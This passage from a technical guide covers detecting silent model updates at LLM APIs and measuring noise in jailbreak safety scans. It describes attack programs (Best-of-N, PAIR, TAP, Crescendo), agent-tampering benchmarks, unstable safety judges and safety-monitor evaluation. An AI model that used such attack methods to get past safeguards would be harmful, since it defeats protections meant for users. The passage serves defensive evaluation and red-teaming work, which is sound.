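| Request | "Hello", before | "Hi", before | "Hello", after | "Hi", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.62 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −1.22 | −0.59 | −0.98 |
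| 4 | −0.49 | −1.20 | −0.59 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "Hi", so S = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.15, because any other split mixes old and new responses and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten requests on each side, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the software tries a random selection of them.

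Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal an update to its answers on, say, fraud. This works because fine-tuning or quantisation typically alters weights throughout the model, and the model uses those weights to process almost any prompt. Longer prompts performed only slightly better in the paper's experiments.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Many services return no logprobs. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for border inputs, prompts where the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied, and monitors the answers to them at the lowest temperature.

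The temperature formula from the first section explains why these prompts are so sensitive. With only two tokens, whose raw scores are z₁ and z₂, it gives the first a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

The gap between the scores is divided by T, so a low temperature magnifies it. The table shows the effect of an update that raises the first token's score by just 0.01.

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | First token ahead by 1 before the update |
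|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | over 99.99%, before and after |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | practically 100%, before and after |
| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.99% | practically 100%, before and after |

At a temperature of 0.001, a prompt whose top two tokens are tied gives each answer half the time, but after a small change to the model's weights it gives one answer almost always. An ordinary prompt gives the same answer before and after, so it can't be used to detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they are not.

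Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. The method finds these prompts by sending many single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. A prompt whose two answers are equally likely will show both in three tries 75% of the time. The deployer then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts and requests three new answers to each prompt at every later check.

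The method compares the new answers with the reference using total variation distance. With two possible answers, this is the difference in one answer's share. If a prompt still splits evenly, its three new answers will all agree a quarter of the time, a distance of 0.5, and otherwise split two to one, a distance of about 0.17. If the tie has broken, they will always agree. Three matching answers on one prompt are therefore weak evidence of a change, but if none of the five prompts had changed, all five would give three matching answers only about once in a thousand checks.

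### Accuracy and cost on small changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also introduces TinyChange, a benchmark of small, known changes to open models. It contains 58 variants of each of five models, which range from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The variants are made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise. The benchmark rates each detection method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher difference score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

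| Method | AUC on TinyChange (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the MMLU test overlap heavily, so the difference in price is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. Logprob tracking was better at detecting the smallest changes, with an AUC of about 0.9 or better even when only one weight in 1,024 was missing. The MMLU test reached that level only when at least one weight in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were.

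The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one sample of each prompt per hour. Each benchmark test compared ten samples with ten others, so a monitor costing $0.14 a year would need about ten hours after an update to collect as many samples. Collecting all ten every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

B3IT performed nearly as well as logprob tracking on an extended version of the benchmark with nine models. It reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for 15 requests every hour. At about the same cost, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

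All the methods in the first study had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. After 16 training steps, a LoRA update had moved one test model's weights over a thousand times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. The benchmark models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The same research group built both TinyChange and the two methods that do best on it. The ranking is plausible because logprobs and near-ties provide much more information, but a deployer shouldn't expect exactly these AUCs from a commercial service.

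### Changes found at commercial endpoints

An endpoint is one model served by one provider. For more than four months in 2025, the logprob researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
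| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

At the overall rate, a deployer would see about one such change every 14 months. The differences between providers are less certain than they may look in the table. If changes occur at random, a provider with a true rate of 0.43 changes per endpoint per year would still have a 5% chance of showing none in OpenAI's 6.9 endpoint-years. Chutes, Nebius and the other companies that host open models seem to change their models more often than OpenAI and xAI do, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models.

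These are also only the large changes. The researchers compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The invented update in the earlier table, with an S of 0.15, would not have counted. A strict rule makes sense when nobody can confirm whether a detected change is real, but it gives up most of the sensitivity that the method showed on TinyChange. Smaller changes could be much more frequent.

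The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes from early in the project, and none confirmed a cause. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 changes, at Chutes, was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same. Two others each appeared at both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so the count includes them twice.

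In B3IT's shorter live trial, Chauvin and colleagues first monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Two more changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers and may reflect a similar replacement. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, although with so few changes the true rate could be anywhere from one to nearly five. Because Together AI announced its change, that case is good evidence that the method works but not that providers conceal their updates.

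In a separate search, Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs at 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one at 73% of the endpoints using 1,000 candidate prompts, and at 78% with more prompts and extra spending on models that reason before answering. The method works on many more services than logprob tracking does, but a deployer can't assume it will work on a given endpoint. In the earlier search for endpoints to monitor, 15,000 requests to a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced no border inputs.

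In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether providers were serving Meta's Llama models as Meta had released them. Their test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, some of which differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. The flagged endpoints may never have changed while a customer was using them, so the result can't be used to estimate how often providers update models, but it shows that a model's name may not accurately describe what a provider serves.

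None of the three live studies tested whether the differences it found affected refusals. The published rates cover changes of any kind, so the share that makes a model easier to misuse is unknown.

### Harmless changes and missed ones

Some detected changes will have nothing to do with safety. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a host of the open model Kimi-K2-0905. Parasail confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. The new machines may have changed the answers slightly without making any of them more dangerous. A month earlier, another host of the same model, DeepInfra, had triggered an alert at nearly every check, so a deployer using it would have learned nothing useful from one more. The endpoint run by the model's developer triggered no alerts in that period.

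The size of a detected shift is also a weak guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems. It is an open question whether it would predict changes in refusals better or worse.

Missed changes matter more. In 2025, only 23% (164 of 710) of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from many providers, returned logprobs. Providers can also make the method harder to use, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. B3IT requires setting the temperature, which OpenAI does not allow for GPT-6 Astra.

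Detectors can also miss changes to a model's settings. Stability Monitor took 18 checks to detect a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6, but it detected every other test change at the next check. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that its own test did no better than chance at telling neighbouring temperatures apart. Logprob tracking can't detect a new sampling temperature, because logprobs describe the probabilities before temperature is applied.

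Results for changes to the model's precision or instructions are mixed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods on two open models, Gemma and Mistral. None could reliably detect that a provider had switched to 8-bit weights. In all six combinations of model and prompt, the paper's own test was the most powerful of the three at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak the model, which is the most safety-relevant change in this literature. However, the test compares a service with a trusted copy of the model, and a deployer can't obtain such a copy of a closed model.

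A larger gap is that these methods can miss changes to a provider's safety filter. If the provider loosens its self-harm filter and leaves the weights alone, the logprobs for "x" stay the same and every border input stays tied, because these inputs don't trigger the filter. Testers could add a few prompts to the bank that the filter only just blocks and a few that it only just allows, so that a new threshold would change some of the outcomes. The detector would then be a very small safety scan, covering only the harm categories that its prompts represent.

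An update may also reach only some requests, such as when a provider tests a new model on part of its traffic. If each request has a 10% chance of going to the new model, about one in five B3IT checks will miss the update because all 15 requests go to the old one. Logprob tracking averages across requests, which also makes a partial update harder to detect. If the two models' logprobs differ by 2 on average, a 10% share changes S by only about 0.2, well below the threshold of 1.0 in the live study.

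*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested this situation. Honest providers choose different sampling settings and default instructions, so the company set its alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate those choices. At those thresholds, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had zero power when 10% of 200 requests went to another model. The company's own method checks for individual responses that would be very surprising from the advertised model. Its power ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 against the main substitutes in the study, but it also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights.

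If the provider updates other customers first, the bank cannot detect the change from its own account, however many requests it sends. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise one-letter prompts, or Chauvin and colleagues' equally short and unusual ones, and keep answering them with the old model. There is no evidence that any provider does this. A deployer who suspects it could use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, though these cost more.

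### A detector as the trigger for scans

A false alert from a detector does much less harm than a false alarm from a safety scan, because it leads to only one unnecessary scan, and nobody has to investigate a supposed regression unless that scan also finds something. The bank can therefore set its threshold well below the one in the live logprob study. But more frequent tests produce more false alerts. Hourly tests at a p-value of 0.01 would produce about 88 a year on an unchanged model if the tests were independent, compared with fewer than four for daily tests. A busy hour is also less likely to trigger a false alert if a daily test spreads its requests over 24 hours.

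The saving can be large. In the previous section, weekly scans of 700 prompts took 3.7 days on average to find a rise in the ASR from 10% to 15%. Suppose the bank scans only every 28 days but also checks for changes daily, and that the detector catches 80% of regressions early enough for a scan to find them within a day. The average wait is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 28 × (1/0.97 − 1/2) = 3.8 days

That is almost the same as before. The bank would run about 18 scans a year (13 on schedule, about four after false alerts and perhaps one after a real change) instead of 52. But if the detector catches only half of regressions, the average wait grows to about eight days, and weekly scanning is better. Nobody has published a measurement of the share of safety regressions a detector catches. It is probably high for a bare model whose weights the provider replaces for everyone at once, and low for a system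 whose safety depends mainly on filters.

A detector can justify scanning less often, but it is a poor reason to stop scheduled scans altogether. Without them, the 3.8-day average no longer holds, because nothing limits how long the fifth of regressions that the detector misses can last. Nothing would prompt the bank to test an unchanged model against newly discovered attacks either.

Detection also depends on which earlier day each check is compared with. The live logprob study compared each day with the one before, which works well for detecting a sudden switch. If a provider moves 5% of traffic to a new model each day, neighbouring days will look nearly identical throughout the three-week rollout. Stability Monitor compares each check with a fixed baseline instead, so the difference grows as the rollout continues. The bank can make both comparisons with the same stored responses.

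After a real change, the detector needs a new baseline, or it will keep reporting the same update. For logprob tracking, this means collecting another set of responses. B3IT may also need new prompts, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. Searching for new ones cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the live trial. The bank should finish the triggered safety scan before accepting the new behaviour as normal.

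## Why two scans of an unchanged model give different results

If the bank's detector raises a false alert and the team runs the full attack suite on an unchanged system, the ASR will probably still differ from the baseline. To interpret the next alert, the team needs to know how large this difference can be and how much sending more requests would reduce it.

### Sampling and serving

The most familiar source of noise is the random choice of tokens, which can make a model refuse a prompt in one run and comply with it in another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this with SORRY-Bench, a suite of 440 unsafe requests in 44 risk categories. The researchers ran it five times on the same small open models at a temperature of 0.7, with a judge at temperature zero. They concluded that chance could shift a model's score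 enough to change a researcher's interpretation. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

They also fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The seeds produced different models, so this isn't run-to-run noise. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most two points on 440 prompts, so much of the gap is probably real, even allowing for the fact that it was the largest they found. A provider that repeats a training run without deliberately changing anything could therefore ship a model that refuses noticeably less.

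Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise, since batching and reused computation can still change an answer. Sampling noise is independent from one prompt to the next, so it tends to cancel out over a large suite. But when a server is busy, these serving effects could change hundreds of answers in the same scan, perhaps in the same direction, and adding prompts wouldn't cancel that. Spreading the runs over time would help. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 212 tasks that can lead coding agents into harmful actions, ran every task once before starting the next round, for four rounds.

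### Randomness in the attacks

Some suites contain programs that write new attacks for each scan. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and tries many versions. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's answer, and TAP searches through a branching tree of such rewrites. Crescendo gradually leads to the harmful request over several turns. Two runs of any of these programs can produce quite different prompts.

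Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested the four programs against five open models with five random seeds. The ASR differed between seeds by up to 20 percentage points for most combinations of attack, model and judge, and by up to 50 for Best-of-N with the larger of two judges. The evaluation set had ten prompts, so one changed result moved the ASR by ten points. A larger suite would vary less. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across seeds.

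Reusing stored prompts removes this variation, but saving only the prompts that worked biases later comparisons. Suppose a program tries 1,000 prompts that each have a 10% chance of working, and saves the 100 or so that did. When the bank runs the saved prompts again, only about ten will work. If the team uses the first run as its baseline, an unchanged model will appear to have become far safer, and this apparent improvement could easily mask a real regression. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts against the model it was built for, although the method behind it had a published ASR of 80%.

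The simplest remedy is to run the saved prompts again and use the second run as the baseline. Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter remedy of saving a prompt only if it succeeds several times in a row. This makes the suite more dependable but leaves out attacks that work only occasionally, which an update could make more reliable.

### Inconsistent and mistaken judges

Some noise comes from the judge that scores the model's answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) repeatedly asked several language-model judges which of two answers they preferred. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs, while Mistral 8x7b changed none. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) had its judge score identical outputs three times and found very little variation for most models. These findings are compatible because *MTMCS-Bench* measured average scores, in which changed verdicts mostly cancel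 out.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested how often a judge would repeat a verdict of "harmful", using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned that verdict k times in a row. Raising k from one to ten lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. With the judge at temperature zero, the ASR did not fall. The largest effect was on Crescendo, whose ASR under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at 1.0.

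These drops exaggerate the noise in an ordinary scan, because ten harmful verdicts in a row are much harder to get than one. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time will get ten in a row only 35% of the time. The drops still show that many verdicts were unstable, so a deployer who can set the judge's temperature to zero should do so. This will make the judge more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

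Repeating the scan won't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. It used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. One judge was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

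The humans labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excludes plain refusals, which make up most of a typical scan and are presumably easier to judge, so the coin-flip result doesn't mean that half of a scan's verdicts are wrong. But when the ASR is low, it depends heavily on a small number of doubtful responses like those in the study.

If neither the model nor the judge has changed, the judge's consistent mistakes appear in both scans and largely cancel in the comparison. An update that changes the model's style can disrupt this. Rephrased refusals raised the ASR in the first section, but a change of style can also lower it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of style alone could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points, so a chattier model might get a lower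 ASR without being any safer.

### Failed requests scored as refusals

A failed request returns no harmful text, so a scanning program that doesn't check for errors may score it as safe. Suppose the true ASR is 10% and the provider's rate limit blocks 15% of the bank's requests. If the program counts the blocked requests as refusals, it will report an ASR of about 8.5%. A later scan, run when traffic is lighter and no requests are blocked, will report 10%, and the bank may mistake the increase for a regression.

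If a provider suspended the account used for scanning, a program that kept running and scored every error as a refusal would report a perfect result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment frequently led to account suspensions.

Feng and colleagues retried attempts that ended in connection errors, rate limits, authentication failures or timeouts, and kept one usable result for each planned run. The bank could do the same and report the number of failed requests beside the ASR. A long, compliant answer is more likely to time out than a short refusal, so timeouts need particular care. A block by the provider's safety filter should count as safe even if it arrives as an error code, because the filter is part of the system being tested.

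### Variation between prompts and within them

The remaining noise has two parts, which respond differently to repetition. Let p be the probability that a given prompt counts as a success on one run, including any randomness in the judge. Some prompts have a higher p than others, and the variance of p across prompts is the between-prompt variance. A single prompt's result also varies from run to run, with variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over all prompts is the within-prompt variance. For n prompts run R times each,

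variance of the ASR = between-prompt variance / n + within-prompt variance / (nR)

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so it leaves out serving effects that change many answers at once.

In an example suite of 200 prompts, 170 never work, 20 work half the time and 10 always work, so the average ASR is 10%. Only the 20 uncertain prompts vary from run to run, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the within-prompt variance is 20 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.025. The between-prompt variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is 0.075 − 0.01 = 0.065. The table converts these figures into standard deviations, in percentage points.

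| Prompts | Runs of each | Requests | Noise when rerunning the same prompts | Noise including the choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.12 | 2.12 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.87 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

With 25 runs instead of one, the noise from rerunning the same prompts falls by four-fifths. The figure in the last column barely moves, and no amount of repetition will bring it below 1.80, because rerunning the same 200 prompts gives no information about how the model would have done on other prompts. Sending 1,000 different prompts of the same kind once each, rather than 200 prompts five times, would halve the figure in that column.

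The column to use depends on the question. When the bank compares two scans of a frozen suite and the model hasn't changed, each prompt has the same p in both scans, so the between-prompt variance cancels out of the difference. With one run per scan, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.12, or about 1.6 points. If the bank had drawn a new set of 200 prompts for the second scan, the standard deviation would be 3.0 points.

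The bank's earlier alarm thresholds used the binomial formula √(ASR × (1 − ASR)/n), which gives 2.12 points here. That is nearly twice the real noise of a frozen suite, so the thresholds were cautious as long as the suite stayed frozen.

The choice of prompts matters again when the bank wants to draw conclusions about attacks outside its suite. Suppose that after an update, six prompts that never worked before work every time. The ASR on the frozen suite has risen by three points, and repeating the scan would confirm it. But another suite of 200 prompts might have contained three such prompts, or nine. The change in p now varies between prompts, with a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points when the three-point rise is used to estimate the average rise over attacks in general.

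Even 1.2 points is optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that the suite is a random sample of all possible attacks. People actually choose attack prompts for convenience or because they have worked before, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

### How much repetition can help

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call the largest possible benefit of repetition the variance ceiling:

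ceiling = 1 + within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance

For the bank's suite, endless repetition would reduce the variance of a score meant to apply to new prompts by a factor of 1.38.

In a test of code generation, 16 models each attempted 99 recent LeetCode problems five times under each of two instructions. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ceiling on the gain from repetition was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, endless repetition would make a confidence interval only 14% narrower. About 80% of the problems were either solved on all five runs or failed on all five, so repetition had little variation to average out.

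These results come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, with an almost deterministic test of whether the code worked. A safety scan at a higher temperature, with an inconsistent judge, could have a higher ceiling. Still, the results Feng and colleagues published for coding agents support the same conclusion. Applying the formula to their counts gives ceilings from about 1.15 to 1.8 for the 11 models, with a median of 1.36.

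Repeating prompts is more useful for a frozen suite, where only the within-prompt variance matters. It also lets the bank measure that variance, which it can't do with one run of each prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem. The bank could run such a pilot once on an unchanged system and use the result to set a more accurate threshold.

### Stable totals and unstable prompts

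An ASR can stay nearly the same from run to run while many individual results change. Feng and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max four times on each of 1,010 combinations of a task and an agent program. The ASR averaged 16.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points between runs, but 158 of the combinations led to harm in some runs and not in others.

The counts imply that about 87 combinations changed result between one run and another. If the system had not changed, roughly half of those would go from safe to harmful and half from harmful to safe, and the totals would typically differ by about nine combinations, or 0.9 points. A manager who saw only the totals would think that almost nothing had happened, while an engineer who read the list of newly failing tasks would find more than forty, even though both the small net difference and the new failures were noise.

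The changes cancel out less in a small sample. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose instructions and supporting files had been tampered with. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 three times on the same 60 cases, ten in each of six risk domains.

| Risk domain | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context trust | 5/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Agency scope | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
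| Execution and runtime | 3/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| Data boundary | 2/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Memory and audit | 7/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| Knowledge supply chain | 4/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| All | 25/60 | 25/60 | 29/60 |

The total number of successful attacks was the same in the first two runs, although successes in the data-boundary domain tripled and those in the supply-chain domain fell from four to one. Fixed rules decided whether each attack had succeeded, so an inconsistent language-model judge can't explain these changes. Reporting results by category, as the bank does to avoid missing a failure confined to one category, means accepting more noise in each category than in the total.

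Jin and colleagues used the same 60 cases to test two defences. Safety instructions reduced successful attacks on Codex from 25 to 18, a slightly larger change than any between the three repeated runs. With automatic guardrails on a different agent, successful attacks rose from 19 to 20, which could easily be noise.

Scores from larger test suites vary less between runs. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models eight times on 1,139 recorded agent sessions at a temperature of 0.7. Most standard deviations were below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22. However, PASTABench measures how well a model acting as a safety monitor decides when to interrupt an agent, not how often attacks succeed. Using recorded sessions also removes the variation that comes from an agent taking a different path each time.

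*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured the noise in individual test scenarios, which the automated auditing tool Petri scored from 1 to 10. For models with their safety training intact, a single run differed from the ten-run average by about 0.38 points, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.04. The second figure probably understates the error, because the nine runs were part of the ten-run average. Averaging nine independent runs should cut the error to about a third, or 0.13 points.

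### The chance of success in several tries

Within-prompt variation also matters for safety itself, since an attacker can send the same prompt again. ASR@n is the expected share of prompts that succeed at least once in n tries. If a prompt succeeded in k of R recorded runs, its contribution is

1 − C(R − k, n) / C(R, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of n runs that contain no success. Feng and colleagues, who use this formula with R = 4, average the result over all combinations of task and agent program. Here it is for five invented prompts with four runs each.

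| Successes in four runs | One try | Two tries | Three tries | Four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ASR@n | 35% | 47% | 55% | 60% |

The attack success rate rises with more tries only because some prompts succeed on some tries and fail on others. Two models with similar rates on one try can therefore have different rates over several. In V³AST-Bench, GPT-5.5 caused harm in 59.9% of single runs and Qwen3.7-Max in 59.0%. When harm in at least one of four runs was counted, the figures were 67.4% and 73.8%, because Qwen3.7-Max had many more mixed results. The comparison is approximate because the two models weren't tested on exactly the same combinations.

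The formula can't estimate the risk over more runs than were recorded. A prompt that works 2% of the time has a 92% chance of failing on all four runs, which would make it look completely safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that this kind of shallow testing made several models appear robust because a large majority of prompts produced no model failures.

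For a determined attacker, very small probabilities matter. The table uses the first section's formula for at least one success in several independent tries.

| Success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

An update that raises the success rate of every prompt from 0.1% to 0.5% roughly quadruples the chance that someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once. In a scan of 200 prompts with one run each, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the bank would almost certainly attribute the extra success to chance. Detecting such a rise takes far more requests. A provider may suspend the attacker's account well before the hundredth try, so for a closely watched service the table is closer to a worst case.

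The overall ASR is not enough to calculate this risk. Suppose every prompt in one suite works 1% of the time, while in another suite one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Both suites have an ASR of 1%. After 100 tries at each prompt, about 63% of the prompts in the first suite will have worked at least once, compared with 1% in the second. If the bank has requests to spare, it should use some to rerun the prompts whose results keep changing between scans.

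## Statistical tests for a regression

Once a team knows how much the ASR of an unchanged system varies, it can calculate how large a rise would be unlikely to come from noise alone. Promptfoo's sample workflow instead uses a round number, failing the nightly run if the ASR exceeds 15%.

### A fixed threshold

Take 200 prompts, each with a 12% chance of success, and a system that never changes. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88), or 4.6. Since 15% of 200 is 30, the run fails at 31 successes or more, and the binomial probabilities from 31 upwards add up to 8.2%. Over 30 daily runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

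1 − (1 − 0.082)^30 = 92%

If instead 40 of the prompts work 60% of the time and the other 160 never work, the average ASR is still 12%, but only 40 prompts can vary, so the standard deviation of the number of successes falls to √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 3.1. The chance of 31 or more successes drops to 1.6% per run, and the chance of at least one such run over the month drops to 38%. The earlier suite gives five times as many false alarms as this one, even though the threshold and average ASR are the same.

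The threshold is also poor at detecting change. If an update triples the ASR from 4% to 12%, a run of the first suite will still pass 92% of the time. A limit of 15% makes sense as the highest ASR a team will tolerate regardless of past results, but whether the system has become worse is a separate question.

### The uncertainty in a single ASR

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The binomial formula from the previous section then gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. For an ASR of 12% on 200 prompts, this is 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 7.5% to 16.5%, so one such scan can't show whether the true rate is above or below 15%.

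This interval breaks down near zero. For two successes in 200, it runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, and a negative ASR is impossible. The Wilson interval, which *The Great Pretender* uses for this reason, avoids the problem:

(ASR + z²/2n ± z × √(ASR × (1 − ASR)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, two successes in 200 give an interval from 0.3% to 3.6%.

If no attack succeeds at all, there is a simple upper bound. A suite whose attacks each work with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of producing no successes. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

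p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A clean scan of 200 prompts is therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to 1.5%, and a clean result on fifty self-harm prompts with one of up to about 6%. Ruling out an ASR above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. The bank could make 3,000 attempts by running its 200 prompts 15 times each, but the bound of 0.1% would then apply only to the average over those 200 prompts. For attacks in general, n is still 200.

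The same mistake can make a confidence interval too narrow. *The Great Pretender* treats 5,000 attempts (1,000 prompts with five seeds each) as independent when calculating its intervals. Miller warns against such pooling because answers to the same question are related. In the previous section's example, the bank ran 200 prompts five times each. Treating these as 1,000 independent prompts gives a standard error of 0.95 points, about half the 1.87 points that would be correct for a claim about attacks in general.

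Prompts can also be related to one another. Miller looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. An attack suite with twenty paraphrases of each harmful request has the same structure, so the team should treat each request as one cluster. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does these calculations for language model evaluations.

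### Comparing two scans

Suppose that 20 of the bank's 200 prompts succeeded before an update and 32 succeeded after it, a rise from 10% to 16%. If the bank has kept only the totals, it has to use an unpaired test. The combined ASR is 52/400, or 13%, so

z = (0.16 − 0.10) / √(0.13 × 0.87 × 2/200) = 1.78

If the system had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7.4% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the bank has not detected a regression.

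If the bank has stored each prompt's result, it can do better.

| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe before | 17 | 163 | 180 |
| Total after | 32 | 168 | 200 |

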